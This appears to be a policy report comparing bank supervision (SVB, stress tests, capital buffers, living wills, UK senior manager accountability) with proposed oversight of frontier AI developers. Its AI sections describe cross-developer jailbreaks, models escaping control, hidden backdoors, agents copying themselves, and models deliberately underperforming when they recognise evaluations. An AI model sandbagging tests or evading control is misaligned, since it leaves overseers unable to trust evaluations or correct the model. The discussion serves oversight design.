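In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for the largest American banks, rejected the idea that supervisors had become too timid. He said they were "plenty assertive – just not about the risks that were SVB's undoing". The bank's 31 open findings partly support him, since 13 concerned computer systems, data or information security and only one concerned interest-rate risk. But the six findings on liquidity covered the stress tests and funding plans that proved inadequate 16 months later,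 so examiners can spend too much time on minor matters and still be too slow on major ones.

The GAO focused on how slowly supervisors acted. Its auditors checked 16 of the findings that examiners had sent to SVB, and all 16 were clear about what the bank had to correct. The Federal Reserve's procedures were much vaguer about what should happen if the bank failed to do so. They listed ten factors for examiners to weigh, including the number of open findings, but set no threshold for that number. The GAO recommended measurable criteria for escalation, and the Federal Reserve agreed.

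American law requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. But at the end of 2022, the capital ratio of SVB's holding company was 12%, higher than the average for banks of its size. The GAO therefore asked Congress to consider other triggers, such as excessive interest-rate risk or poor management. Federal Reserve officials defended their discretion, and FDIC officials pointed out that the warning signs of the last crisis may not apply to the next.

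That is a good objection to a fixed list of dangers, but a weaker one to a time limit. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider escalating any serious finding that a bank has left uncorrected for a whole examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to. Signature Bank in New York failed two days after SVB. The FDIC had criticised its liquidity planning in 2018, so under the new rule examiners would have had to consider escalation as early as 2019. Instead, the FDIC took enforcement action the day before the bank failed.

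### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

SVB was one bank, and successful supervision rarely makes the news. The average effect of supervision is hard to measure because examiners spend more time on risky banks. Comparing banks that get more supervision with banks that get less could make supervision look harmful, much as comparing hospital patients with other people could make hospitals look dangerous.

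Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got round this problem by using the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, whose boundaries reflect where the banking centres were in 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A mid-sized bank can therefore be one of the most important in its district, while a nearly identical bank in another district ranks much lower.

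Hirtle and her colleagues used examiners' time records for 2006 to 2014 to show that banks at the top of their district received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. They then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked banks had 15–25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and their earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9–10% fall in the volatility of earnings. The researchers compare this to the extra safety from 1.5 to 2 percentage points of additional capital.

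The method leaves out the very largest banks because they have no match. Hours do not measure the quality of an examiner's work, and Hirtle and colleagues admit that being a leading local bank might bring other advantages that reduce risk. They also work for the New York Fed, which is itself a supervisor.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. It covers thrifts, savings institutions that mainly made home loans, in the 1980s. In September 1983 the body that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the decade, three thrifts per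 supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

The office had moved for better transport links, not because of the condition of local thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore compare the district's roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts with others that faced the same rules but had kept their supervisors. The thrifts that had lost their supervisors raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger. More of them failed, and their failures cost the insurance fund more, partly because officials were slower to close insolvent thrifts. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, showed no such pattern.

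In 1986 the national authorities sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche. An early version of their study reports that the extra risk-taking stopped once the reinforcements arrived. Both researchers work for the Federal Reserve Board, but the comparison is hard to explain away. It shows what happens when supervision almost disappears just after Congress has let an industry into riskier business, but it is weaker evidence about the value of adding one examiner to a team of nine.

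A third line of research compares supervisors with each other. Federal and state officials take turns examining smaller state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation to compare the ratings each group gave the same bank. They found persistent differences, with federal officials generally stricter. Because the rules were the same, these differences came from the officials applying them. According to Kandrac and Schlusche, the study also suggests that banks under a lenient supervisor put off corrections until a stricter one arrives.

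These studies are good evidence that supervision usually reduces risk, and Hirtle and colleagues found no sign that it hurts banks' performance. SVB's failure does not contradict these findings. Its supervisors spent far more hours on the bank in 2022 and learned a good deal from the extra work, but they were too slow to issue orders based on what they found.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the tendency of a regulator to serve the firms it oversees at the public's expense. In material capture, regulators favor firms in return for a reward, usually the hope of a well-paid job. Capture can also be cultural and involve no reward, because examiners who spend years among bankers, and perhaps admire them, can come to see risk as the bankers do.

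The best-known American allegation of cultural capture comes from Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs and later dismissed. She had secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues, and in 2014 ProPublica and *This American Life* published excerpts. In them, colleagues hesitate to confront Goldman over a deal that worried them, and a manager presses Segarra to soften her conclusion about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her because of her findings. The excerpts come from one team at one bank, so they cannot show how common such deference was. In 2019 the GAO examined the safeguards at another agency, the OCC, and concluded that the OCC could do more to address the risk of capture (GAO-19-69).

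The Federal Reserve's review found no evidence of unethical behaviour by SVB's supervisors. However, they accepted the bank's own account of its liquidity shortfall and gave it credit for looking for a chief risk officer. Regulatory capture might explain this, but so might caution or a belief that their leaders wanted leniency. Tarullo notes that supervision of the banks that failed in 2023 had been weak for several years, under leaders appointed by presidents of both parties. A remedy aimed only at capture would not address the other possible causes.

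Rotating examiners is the most common remedy. At SVB, the change of team in 2021 worked at first, because the new examiners had more experience with large banks and found serious weaknesses in their first major examination. But they then hesitated for months to overrule colleagues who had recently approved the bank. New examiners therefore need permission to disagree with their predecessors and time to rebuild the knowledge lost when those predecessors leave.

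Federal law makes senior examiners wait a year before they work for a bank they have examined. This cooling-off period removes the most obvious temptation, which is to go easy on a bank in the hope of a job there, but it does nothing about attitudes that examiners and bankers share. Moving examiners out of bank offices is meant to help with those, though the distance may weaken supervision. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017), cited by Hirtle and colleagues, found that banks took more risk and earned less after a nearby supervisory office closed.

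Horizontal reviews make it harder for a supervisory team to excuse the bank it oversees. SVB took part in the annual liquidity review for the first time in 2023. The reviewers tentatively concluded that the bank had no good basis for assuming that many withdrawals in a crisis would come only after the first 30 days. They were right, but SVB failed before they finished the review. SVB's own examiners had been waiting for the results before taking a firmer line on liquidity.

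Outside review of bank supervisors works only if the reviewers are independent. Federal Reserve staff in Washington graded the San Francisco Fed's supervision every year, and from 2019 to 2022 they rated its work on regional and large banks "Strong" or "Effective". In 2022 they praised the SVB team's "superior ability". Some of the same staff had taken part in the decisions about SVB's ratings, so they were partly grading their own work. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that this arrangement may also lead local examiners to defer to the Washington staff.

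### Deadlines and growth at AI developers

Suppose examiners discover that too many employees of a frontier developer can copy the weights of its best model. A clear letter would not be enough, since SVB's examiners wrote clear letters about weaknesses of this kind. The finding would need a deadline, a named official who must act if the company misses it, and a consequence chosen in advance, such as a ban on giving any more staff access to the model. The official could still extend the deadline but would have to explain why in writing, as FDIC examiners have had to do since 2023. The deadline would also have to be short by banking standards, because banks often take more than a year to resolve a finding, and a developer can release several models in that time.

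The supervisor would also need to stop a company from passing a test by changing it. SVB's managers altered their assumptions when the results were bad, and examiners planned to look into the liquidity changes months later. An AI developer could similarly redefine one of its own danger thresholds after its model had crossed it. Examiners could require the old result to stand until they had approved the new method.

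A frontier developer can also outgrow its legal category, perhaps faster than SVB did. Because California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a young developer could grow quickly and face the strictest duties only the following January. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, which also counts planned spending, would cover it sooner. Under either test, the supervisor could assign staff while a company was still approaching the threshold and treat any earlier clean record as out of date. The most urgent duties, such as protecting model weights, could apply from the first day, without the long transition SVB received.

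## Stress tests, capital buffers and failure plans after the 2008 crisis

The problems that SVB's examiners missed were mostly inside the one bank they were responsible for. In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, by contrast, much of the danger lay in what the large banks had in common and what they owed one another. Supervisors could have judged each bank fairly on its own and still missed that danger.

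### What bank-by-bank supervision missed

Many banks had bought American home loans or securities backed by them. A bank could reasonably expect to sell these securities if it needed cash, as long as the other holders were not selling too. When house prices fell across the country, all the holders lost money at once, and each sale of the securities pushed their prices down further for the other holders.

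Banks also depended on one another for funding, often through overnight loans. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, lenders could not tell which firm would fail next, so they cut lending to sound firms as well as weak ones. The insurer American International Group had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities for banks in several countries. Its failure would have hurt them all at once, and the US government rescued it the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy.

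Rescues like this do lasting harm because they lead lenders to expect the government to save the largest banks. Those lenders charge the banks less interest and ask fewer questions, so the banks can grow larger and take more risk. An examiner who supervises only one bank has little reason to object to its cheap funding.

Macroprudential regulation targets risks that build up across a whole industry. After the crisis, governments made the largest banks hold extra capital. They also gave regulators a countercyclical buffer, a capital requirement that officials can raise when lending is growing unusually fast and lower in a downturn. Regulators now run regular stress tests, which put large banks through the same hypothetical recession, and require those banks to plan for their own failure.

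### The annual stress test

The Federal Reserve ran its first stress test in 2009 and made the tests annual under a 2012 rule. The tests cover companies with at least $100 billion in assets, though the smaller ones generally take part every other year. Officials write a scenario for a severe recession, collect data from the banks, and use the Federal Reserve's own models to project each bank's losses, income and capital over the next nine quarters.

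The most important result is the core capital ratio, which is a bank's common equity (chiefly shareholders' money) divided by its risk-weighted assets. To calculate risk-weighted assets, regulators give more weight to loans and investments they consider riskier.

In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, the economy shrank by 4.6%, house prices fell by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the 32 banks in the test would lose a combined total of nearly $708 billion. Their combined core capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, still far above the legal minimum of 4.5%. The fall of 1.6 percentage points was smaller than in recent years.

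A good stress test result shows only that banks could survive the recession it simulated. Interest rates fell in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, whereas SVB got into trouble because rates rose.

The tests have still probably made banks safer. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, cites a September 2025 speech by Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who ordered the review of SVB. He said that large banks' core capital ratios had risen from 5% to 12% or more since the crisis, and that the stress test had "directly contributed" to the increase. Regulators also tightened the ordinary capital rules over the same years, so it is hard to say how much of it came from the tests.

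### From test result to capital buffer

During the crisis, some banks went on paying dividends and bonuses while their finances deteriorated. Regulators responded by requiring a buffer of capital above the legal minimum. A bank that uses part of its buffer can stay open, but it faces limits on payments to shareholders and on executives' bonuses. The buffer was originally 2.5% of risk-weighted assets for every bank. For large banks, the Federal Reserve (2020) replaced this with a figure that depends on each bank's stress test result.

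The Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, a proposal from April 2025, describes how officials calculate a bank's stress capital buffer. They add the projected fall in the bank's core capital ratio, from its starting point to its lowest point, to four quarters of planned dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The minimum buffer is 2.5%.

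A hypothetical bank has $500 billion in risk-weighted assets and $60 billion in common equity. It plans to pay $3 billion in dividends over the year and is important enough to the financial system to face a 1% capital surcharge.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting core ratio | $60 billion ÷ $500 billion | 12.0% |
| Lowest ratio in the test | Projected by the Federal Reserve | 8.8% |
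| Projected fall | 12.0 − 8.8 | 3.2 points |
| Planned dividends | $3 billion ÷ $500 billion | 0.6% |
| Stress capital buffer | 3.2 + 0.6 | 3.8% |
| Total requirement | 4.5 minimum + 3.8 buffer + 1.0 surcharge | 9.3% |

The bank needs $46.5 billion in capital and has $13.5 billion more than that. If it held only the required 9.3% when the imagined recession arrived, it could absorb the losses, pay its dividends and finish with 5.5%, which is the legal minimum plus the surcharge. If the projected fall were 1.2 points and dividends were 0.5%, the sum would be only 1.7%, so the buffer would be set at the 2.5% floor. A bank that objects to its preliminary figure can cut its planned dividends or ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider, as Morgan Stanley did in 2025.

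Capital requirements vary widely between banks. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2025) lists a requirement of 11.5% for JPMorgan Chase from October 2025, including a 4.5% surcharge for its importance to the financial system. DB USA, an American holding company of Deutsche Bank, had a requirement of 16% because its stress buffer alone was 11.5%. For 12 of the 31 banks listed, the stress buffer was at its 2.5% floor, so the stress test added nothing to the old fixed buffer. None of the totals included a countercyclical buffer.

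### The argument over a published test

Banks have long complained that their requirements change unpredictably from year to year. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would revise its stress tests, and banking groups sued it the same month. According to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*, the groups argued that officials should have to seek public comment on the scenarios before using them.

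The April 2025 proposal was to average the projected falls from the two latest tests. If the invented bank's ratio had fallen by only 2.2 points the year before, the average would be 2.7 points. Its buffer would shrink from 3.8% to 3.3%, and it would need $2.5 billion less capital. The larger fall would also count toward the following year's average.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed publishing its stress-test models for comment, along with each year's scenarios. To leave time for this, it also proposed basing the tests on banks' finances at the end of September instead of December, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that new ones could reflect public comments on the models. As a result, the June 2026 test did not change any bank's buffer.

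The Federal Reserve Board approved the main changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, Bao's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the Federal Reserve will seek comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. Averaging will begin in 2028. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sudden market shocks in each test, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. Officials expect the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing the overall level of capital.

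Barr cast the only vote against. He had already dissented in February, arguing that public comment on the models would "cause the tests to stagnate" and that the frozen buffers were an early example (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*). He also objected that recent changes to the models had made the test less severe.

Banks may also learn to fit a test they know in advance. If a published model projects small losses on one kind of loan, a bank can lower its buffer by making more of those loans, whether or not they are safe. Banks did much the same with the credit lines that Tarullo described. Fitting the test could also make the industry more fragile, because every bank would have the same reason to buy assets whose risk the model understates, and banks would again hold similar assets. A supervisor quoted by GARP replied that examiners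 can watch for such changes in banks' portfolios and respond. The Federal Reserve's staff cuts and its new limits on horizontal reviews will make that harder.

The banks also have a fair argument that a secret model is a poor basis for a legal requirement that can cost a company billions of dollars, and that outside comment may reveal errors. Christopher Appel, listed as a staff contact on the April 2025 proposal, has since moved to the campaign group Better Markets. According to Bao, he thinks the Federal Reserve should stop using an "increasingly hollow" exercise to set capital, and instead use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. This would largely resolve the dispute, because regulators could set capital by public rules and keep the tests unpredictable, since the results would no longer automatically determine requirements.

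### Plans for failure

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest American banks to write a resolution plan, or "living will", for how they could fail in an orderly way without a public rescue. In the usual design, only the parent company goes bankrupt. Its shareholders and bondholders take the losses, while the subsidiaries that hold deposits and process payments stay open until someone buys them or winds them down.

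A failure plan works only if the bank prepares while it is healthy. It has to know which subsidiary owns each computer system, make sure suppliers cannot cancel their contracts as soon as the parent fails, and keep enough cash where it will be needed. Drawing up the plan often reveals undocumented dependencies between parts of the bank.

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review banks' failure plans. If both find that a plan is not credible and the bank doesn't correct it, they can impose stricter capital rules or limit the bank's growth, and may eventually order it to sell businesses. In December 2016 they barred Wells Fargo from setting up foreign banking units or buying non-bank companies until it fixed its plan, which it did within months.

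Failure plans have a weaker record in a panic. When Credit Suisse was collapsing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it up but instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with state support. The same month, American officials guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature Bank, including those above the insurance limit. A failure plan can make a bank easier to close, but officials may still decide that a rescue is safer.

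### A macroprudential proposal for AI developers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes adapting stress tests, capital buffers and failure plans to frontier developers. Developers' own safety policies mostly cover a single model or release, much as bank supervision before 2008 focused on individual banks. But a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, may work against similar systems at several companies before any of them has finished its internal review.

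The proposal covers AI that developers use inside their own companies for research, testing and production. They often run their most capable models internally before releasing them, and most regulation applies only when a product reaches the public. Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary scheme that legislators could later make compulsory.

One half of the scheme is a reporting system, based on a 2024 proposal by the Federation of American Scientists. People who find problems, such as a developer's testers, outside researchers and government evaluators, would report them to a government coordinator. The reports would cover dangerous capabilities (in hacking or biology, for instance), signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches such as stolen weights, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors. Each report would include the evidence, the state of the company's security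 and where the model was in use, but not the weights or users' data.

The coordinator would rank the reports by severity and pass each one to one of four expert groups, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would have agreed on its first steps in advance, such as isolating a network or withdrawing access. The coordinator would also look for patterns across companies. If the same kind of jailbreak worked on two developers' models within one reporting period, that would count as a warning about the industry. A weakness in a cloud provider, data source or testing tool that several developers share might also count as one.

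Mehta proposes that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, should receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should evaluate them. Neither has the power to demand such reports or act on them.

### Computing a buffer for internal AI

The other half of the scheme sets "safety buffers" for each model. These are restrictions on how a developer may use the model, along with extra testing and independent audits, rather than sums of money. Three measures determine how strict the buffers are.

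Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A powerful model in a sealed test environment would otherwise score close to zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum R for very capable models.

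Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave. The coordinator multiplies each tester's hours by a weight for independence and another for access, then adds the results. A tester who can see the model's internal workings gets an access weight of 1, and one who can only send the model questions gets 0.2.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently a model behaves safely on a standard set of hostile prompts and long tasks. A low score means that the model's good behaviour is unreliable under these conditions.

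Mehta works through an invented example of a research agent with about 400 users inside a major developer. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is estimated at 0.70 but could be as high as 0.85, because the company disclosed only part of what the agent can do. Its reach is estimated at 0.15 but could be 0.25, because it writes to a software pipeline that feeds other systems. The best estimate of ECAR is 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15, or about 3.2 × 10^25. However, the coordinator uses the upper ends of the ranges, so a company that discloses less gets stricter treatment. Here the upper ends give 6.4 × 10^25, which puts the model in the strictest tier, beginning at 5 × 10^25.

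The testing figures are lower than they first look:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| An outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. The agent has 588 hours and scores 0.62, so it meets neither requirement. The developer must isolate it from most of the network, stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit is complete, and give it no new users or tools. Independent evaluators must also test it before the coordinator reconsiders its tier.

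Two further measures apply to the industry rather than to single models. The most important developers would face stricter buffers overall, as the largest banks do. A Capability Surge Index would track how fast their combined ECAR was rising, along with progress on standard tests and any dangerous thresholds models had crossed. When the index rose quickly, the coordinator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten every buffer. Bank regulators use credit growth relative to the economy in the same way to set the countercyclical buffer.

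The arithmetic is clear, but some of the incentives are not what Mehta wants. In the example, the developer could make up the missing 412 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff alone. The evaluation order would prevent this for a model already in trouble, but the 1,000-hour floor alone would not.

A more serious flaw is that the scales for autonomy and reach always give the leading system a score of 1, so every developer could give its agents far more freedom without the scores changing much. The combined ECAR would then miss the kind of industry-wide build-up it is meant to detect, unless other parts of the index captured it. ECAR also has the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan described in training thresholds, since a model can gain ability from computing power used after training.

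### What the proposal has not tested

Mehta ran no experiments and describes all the thresholds as illustrative. The weights for testers' access are also placeholders. Nobody has shown that two trained evaluators would give the same model similar scores, or that a model with a better score causes less harm. As a first trial, Mehta suggests a series of exercises, such as simulations of an insider theft or a surge in capability at several developers. Organisers would measure how quickly people sorted the reports, whether they adopted the fixes and how long an intruder went unnoticed.

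The scheme also depends on developers complying and on governments wanting to run it. Mehta expects companies to game the measures, as banks did when they used their own models to make their assets look less risky. International bank regulators responded by requiring that a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets be at least 72.5% of the figure produced by a standard method. For AI, Mehta suggests standard scoring tables, outside audits, and publication of both the company's score and the standard one. The coordinator might misuse the reports to spy on developers or coerce them, so the scheme would limit what the coordinator could collect and would expire unless legislators renewed it.

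Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in several ways. There is no equivalent for a model's capabilities of accountants checking a bank's balance sheet, and nobody constantly reprices AI safety risk as investors do a bank's risk. Capabilities change within weeks or months, while credit booms take years. If bank buffers fail, a central bank can lend to stop the panic, but no institution could do anything similar once a misaligned system had spread. Mehta therefore accepts that ratios and tiers might create false confidence, and treats them as measures to test and correct before anyone relies on them.

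### How well each tool fits

A regulator could adapt the stress test into an exercise that gives every frontier developer the same scenario in the same week, such as the theft of an administrator's password or an internal agent that starts copying itself. Officials would compare how long each company took to notice, who had the authority to stop the system and whether it stopped. The results would reveal weaknesses shared by several developers that separate examinations might miss. Officials should keep the scenarios secret and change them often, since developers could prepare for a known exercise as banks can for a published test. Testing the models themselves is also difficult because some have deliberately underperformed when they recognised an evaluation.

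Capital buffers are a poor model for overseeing AI companies. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of a bank's losses, whatever caused them, and regulators can add up both. There is no agreed quantity that absorbs harm from AI in the same way. Hours of testing may make an accident less likely, but they do not absorb the damage if a model helps someone release a pathogen. Money or insurance could cover smaller harms, such as a customer's losses from a data breach.

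The bank buffer's automatic restrictions would still be useful for overseeing AI companies. A bank that falls below its capital requirement faces limits on payouts without anyone having to prove misconduct. A developer that fell behind on agreed testing could likewise lose permission to give a model more users or tools until it caught up. An automatic restriction would avoid much of the delay that occurred in enforcement at SVB.

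Failure plans apply more directly to AI companies than stress tests or capital buffers do. A frontier developer can run out of money like any other company, and its creditors would then want to sell its model weights, which are a valuable asset. A plan could name a custodian for the weights, specify who may buy them and keep security staff in their jobs during the bankruptcy. It could also list every place where copies exist, including rented data centres, and keep the hosting contracts in force after the company fails.

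A failure plan also needs to protect users. A hospital or software company that has built its systems around one model cannot replace it quickly, and rivals may not have the computing power to take on all the failed developer's customers at once. The plan could guarantee several months of service, either from the developer's computers or from another company licensed to run the model.

A bank's living will is meant to keep services going, but a dangerous AI model may have to stop immediately, even if its developer is solvent. Mehta's version of the living will is therefore a plan for retiring a model or shutting it down in an emergency. Keeping services going conflicts with stopping the model, so a developer would need to decide in advance which services could continue on an older model and which would have to end. It would also need to rehearse the shutdown to find out what else stopped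 working. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included similar commitments to pause, but according to Mehta the company replaced them in February 2026 with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

A developer would also have to pay for an orderly closure when it has the least money. Regulators could therefore require a reserve to cover several months of security, computing and essential staff. They could estimate that sum far more easily than the cost of an AI disaster.

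## Britain's rules on the personal responsibility of bank managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain placed duties on the people who run banks, in addition to the stress tests, capital buffers and failure plans it required of the banks themselves. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016, a named person is responsible for each important part of a bank's business, and regulators can fine or ban that person for handling it badly. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) shares the work with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

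### Why regulators sanctioned so few bankers

The British government's cash support for failing banks peaked at £133 billion, more than £2,000 per person in the country. In 2012 Parliament appointed members of both Houses to a Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards to find out what had gone wrong. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), described regulators who "seemed almost powerless" to punish those in charge.

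Regulators could already impose very large fines and permanent bans, but they could rarely prove that a particular senior banker was to blame. Committees made the big decisions, managers delegated widely, and those at the top said they had not known what was happening below them. The Commission called this an "accountability firewall". Under the old system, regulators approved thousands of people for jobs in banking, but nobody had to record what each person was responsible for. Supervisors abroad had the same difficulty, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), partly because many treated a bank's board and senior managers as collective bodies.

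The Commission was willing to keep committees and delegation, but it wanted one senior person to remain responsible whatever the committee decided, because "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". It rejected a government proposal to presume that directors of a failed bank were unfit to run another. The presumption might have deterred new directors willing to help a struggling bank, and powerful executives could have avoided it by declining the title of director.

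The Commission also proposed reversing the burden of proof. Once regulators had won a case against a bank, the responsible manager would have had to show that he or she took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Parliament abandoned this idea in 2016, so regulators still have to prove that a manager's steps were inadequate. The Commission also wanted to make reckless mismanagement of a bank a crime. Parliament created an offence of this kind, and later made some managers of online services criminally liable under the Online Safety Act.

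### How the regime works

Before a bank appoints a new head of operations, it must satisfy itself that she is "fit and proper" by checking her qualifications, competence and character and asking her employers of the past six years for references. It must then apply to the regulators, and she cannot take up the post until they approve her. The same applies to the chief executive, the finance chief and other top executives, and to the outside directors who chair the board and its audit, risk and pay committees.

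With its application to appoint a senior manager, the bank sends a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what she will answer for. Some responsibilities come with the job. The bank must also assign a list of others to its senior managers, including handling whistleblowers and outsourced work. A management responsibilities map shows who holds each responsibility across the whole firm, so that a supervisor can look for gaps and overlaps.

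A senior manager must take reasonable steps to control her part of the business and keep it within the rules, and she must delegate with care. Regulators may take action if she falls short, but she does not have to guarantee that nothing goes wrong.

The next layer of staff, whose work could still do serious harm, do not need regulators' approval, but the bank must certify each of them as fit and proper on appointment and every year after that. Conduct rules requiring integrity, skill and care, and openness with regulators apply to almost everyone except support staff such as cleaners. Separate pay rules require banks to hold back part of senior people's bonuses for several years, so that banks can cancel it if problems emerge.

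The PRA uses the regime mainly in everyday supervision. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that, in letters sent after important meetings, the regulator increasingly asks banks to name the senior manager who will deal with each risk. Sam Woods, who then ran the PRA, said in 2018 that supervisors would ask "which senior manager is on the hook". SVB's examiners sent their findings to the bank, and a rule of this kind would have made it harder for each executive to treat those findings as somebody else's job.

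### TSB's computer migration

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB the following year, intending to move it to Sabadell's own software. TSB hired Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, SABIS, to build and run the new system, and SABIS in turn relied on outside suppliers.

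After one postponement, TSB made the switch over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but many customers could not get into their accounts online or by telephone, and all 550 branches had problems. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022 the FCA fined the bank £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million.

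The PRA also pursued Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer. His statement of responsibilities included "designing and managing the Migration Programme". He was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish company he had run before joining TSB.

Much of the case against Abarca in the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) concerns a letter of 5 April 2018, in which SABIS told TSB it was confident the system would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS was relying on assurances from its suppliers that contained caveats and were partly statements of what the suppliers hoped to do. In a memorandum recommending that the migration go ahead, Abarca gave the letter one paragraph and said he was satisfied with it. He did not find out whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances, and the board's papers did not include the letter. He had also failed to make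 TSB formally reassess SABIS after earlier, smaller launches went badly.

On 13 April 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620, reduced by 30% from £116,600 because he had agreed to settle. It accepted that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration in 2017, and that he had believed throughout that TSB would not switch until it was ready. His mistake was to accept a supplier's word without checking it enough. This is the kind of case the Commission had in mind, in which a failure involves several companies and many people but one executive has a documented duty to prevent it. Even so, the PRA took almost five years to reach a result.

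### Jes Staley's letter

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined him £642,430 for how he responded to a whistleblower's letter, but he kept his job.

His second case concerned his friendship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Staley approved a letter in which Barclays told the FCA that the two men had not been close and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank. The FCA obtained hundreds of emails, and in some of them Staley called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. The two men were in touch in the days before Barclays announced his appointment in October 2015.

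The FCA decided in May 2023 to ban Jes Staley and fine him £1.8 million. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal, a court that can reconsider regulators' decisions. On 26 June 2025 the tribunal upheld the ban, finding that he had acted recklessly and without integrity and had not been open with the regulator. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), the tribunal cut the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had meanwhile withheld deferred shares from him. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), issued on 23 July, bars him from any senior management role in a regulated financial business.

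The FCA won this case using a letter that Staley had approved and his own emails contradicting it, so it did not need a statement of responsibilities. Breaches of candour are easier to prove than poor management, and regulators seem increasingly ready to pursue them. *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes a trend towards action against senior managers who fail to disclose important information.

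### Whether the regime changed behaviour

In the PRA's survey for its 2020 review, 94% of the senior managers and 96% of the firms that replied thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the survey covered less than a tenth of the firms the PRA regulates. A bigger problem than the small sample is that a bank has an obvious reason to tell its supervisor that its rules work. The PRA itself advised caution about this.

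Bank employees had less reason to flatter the PRA. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked staff at its member firms whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. That rise is modest, and the survey's coverage was widening over those years. All British banks came under the regime at once, so unlike with the American thrifts, there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

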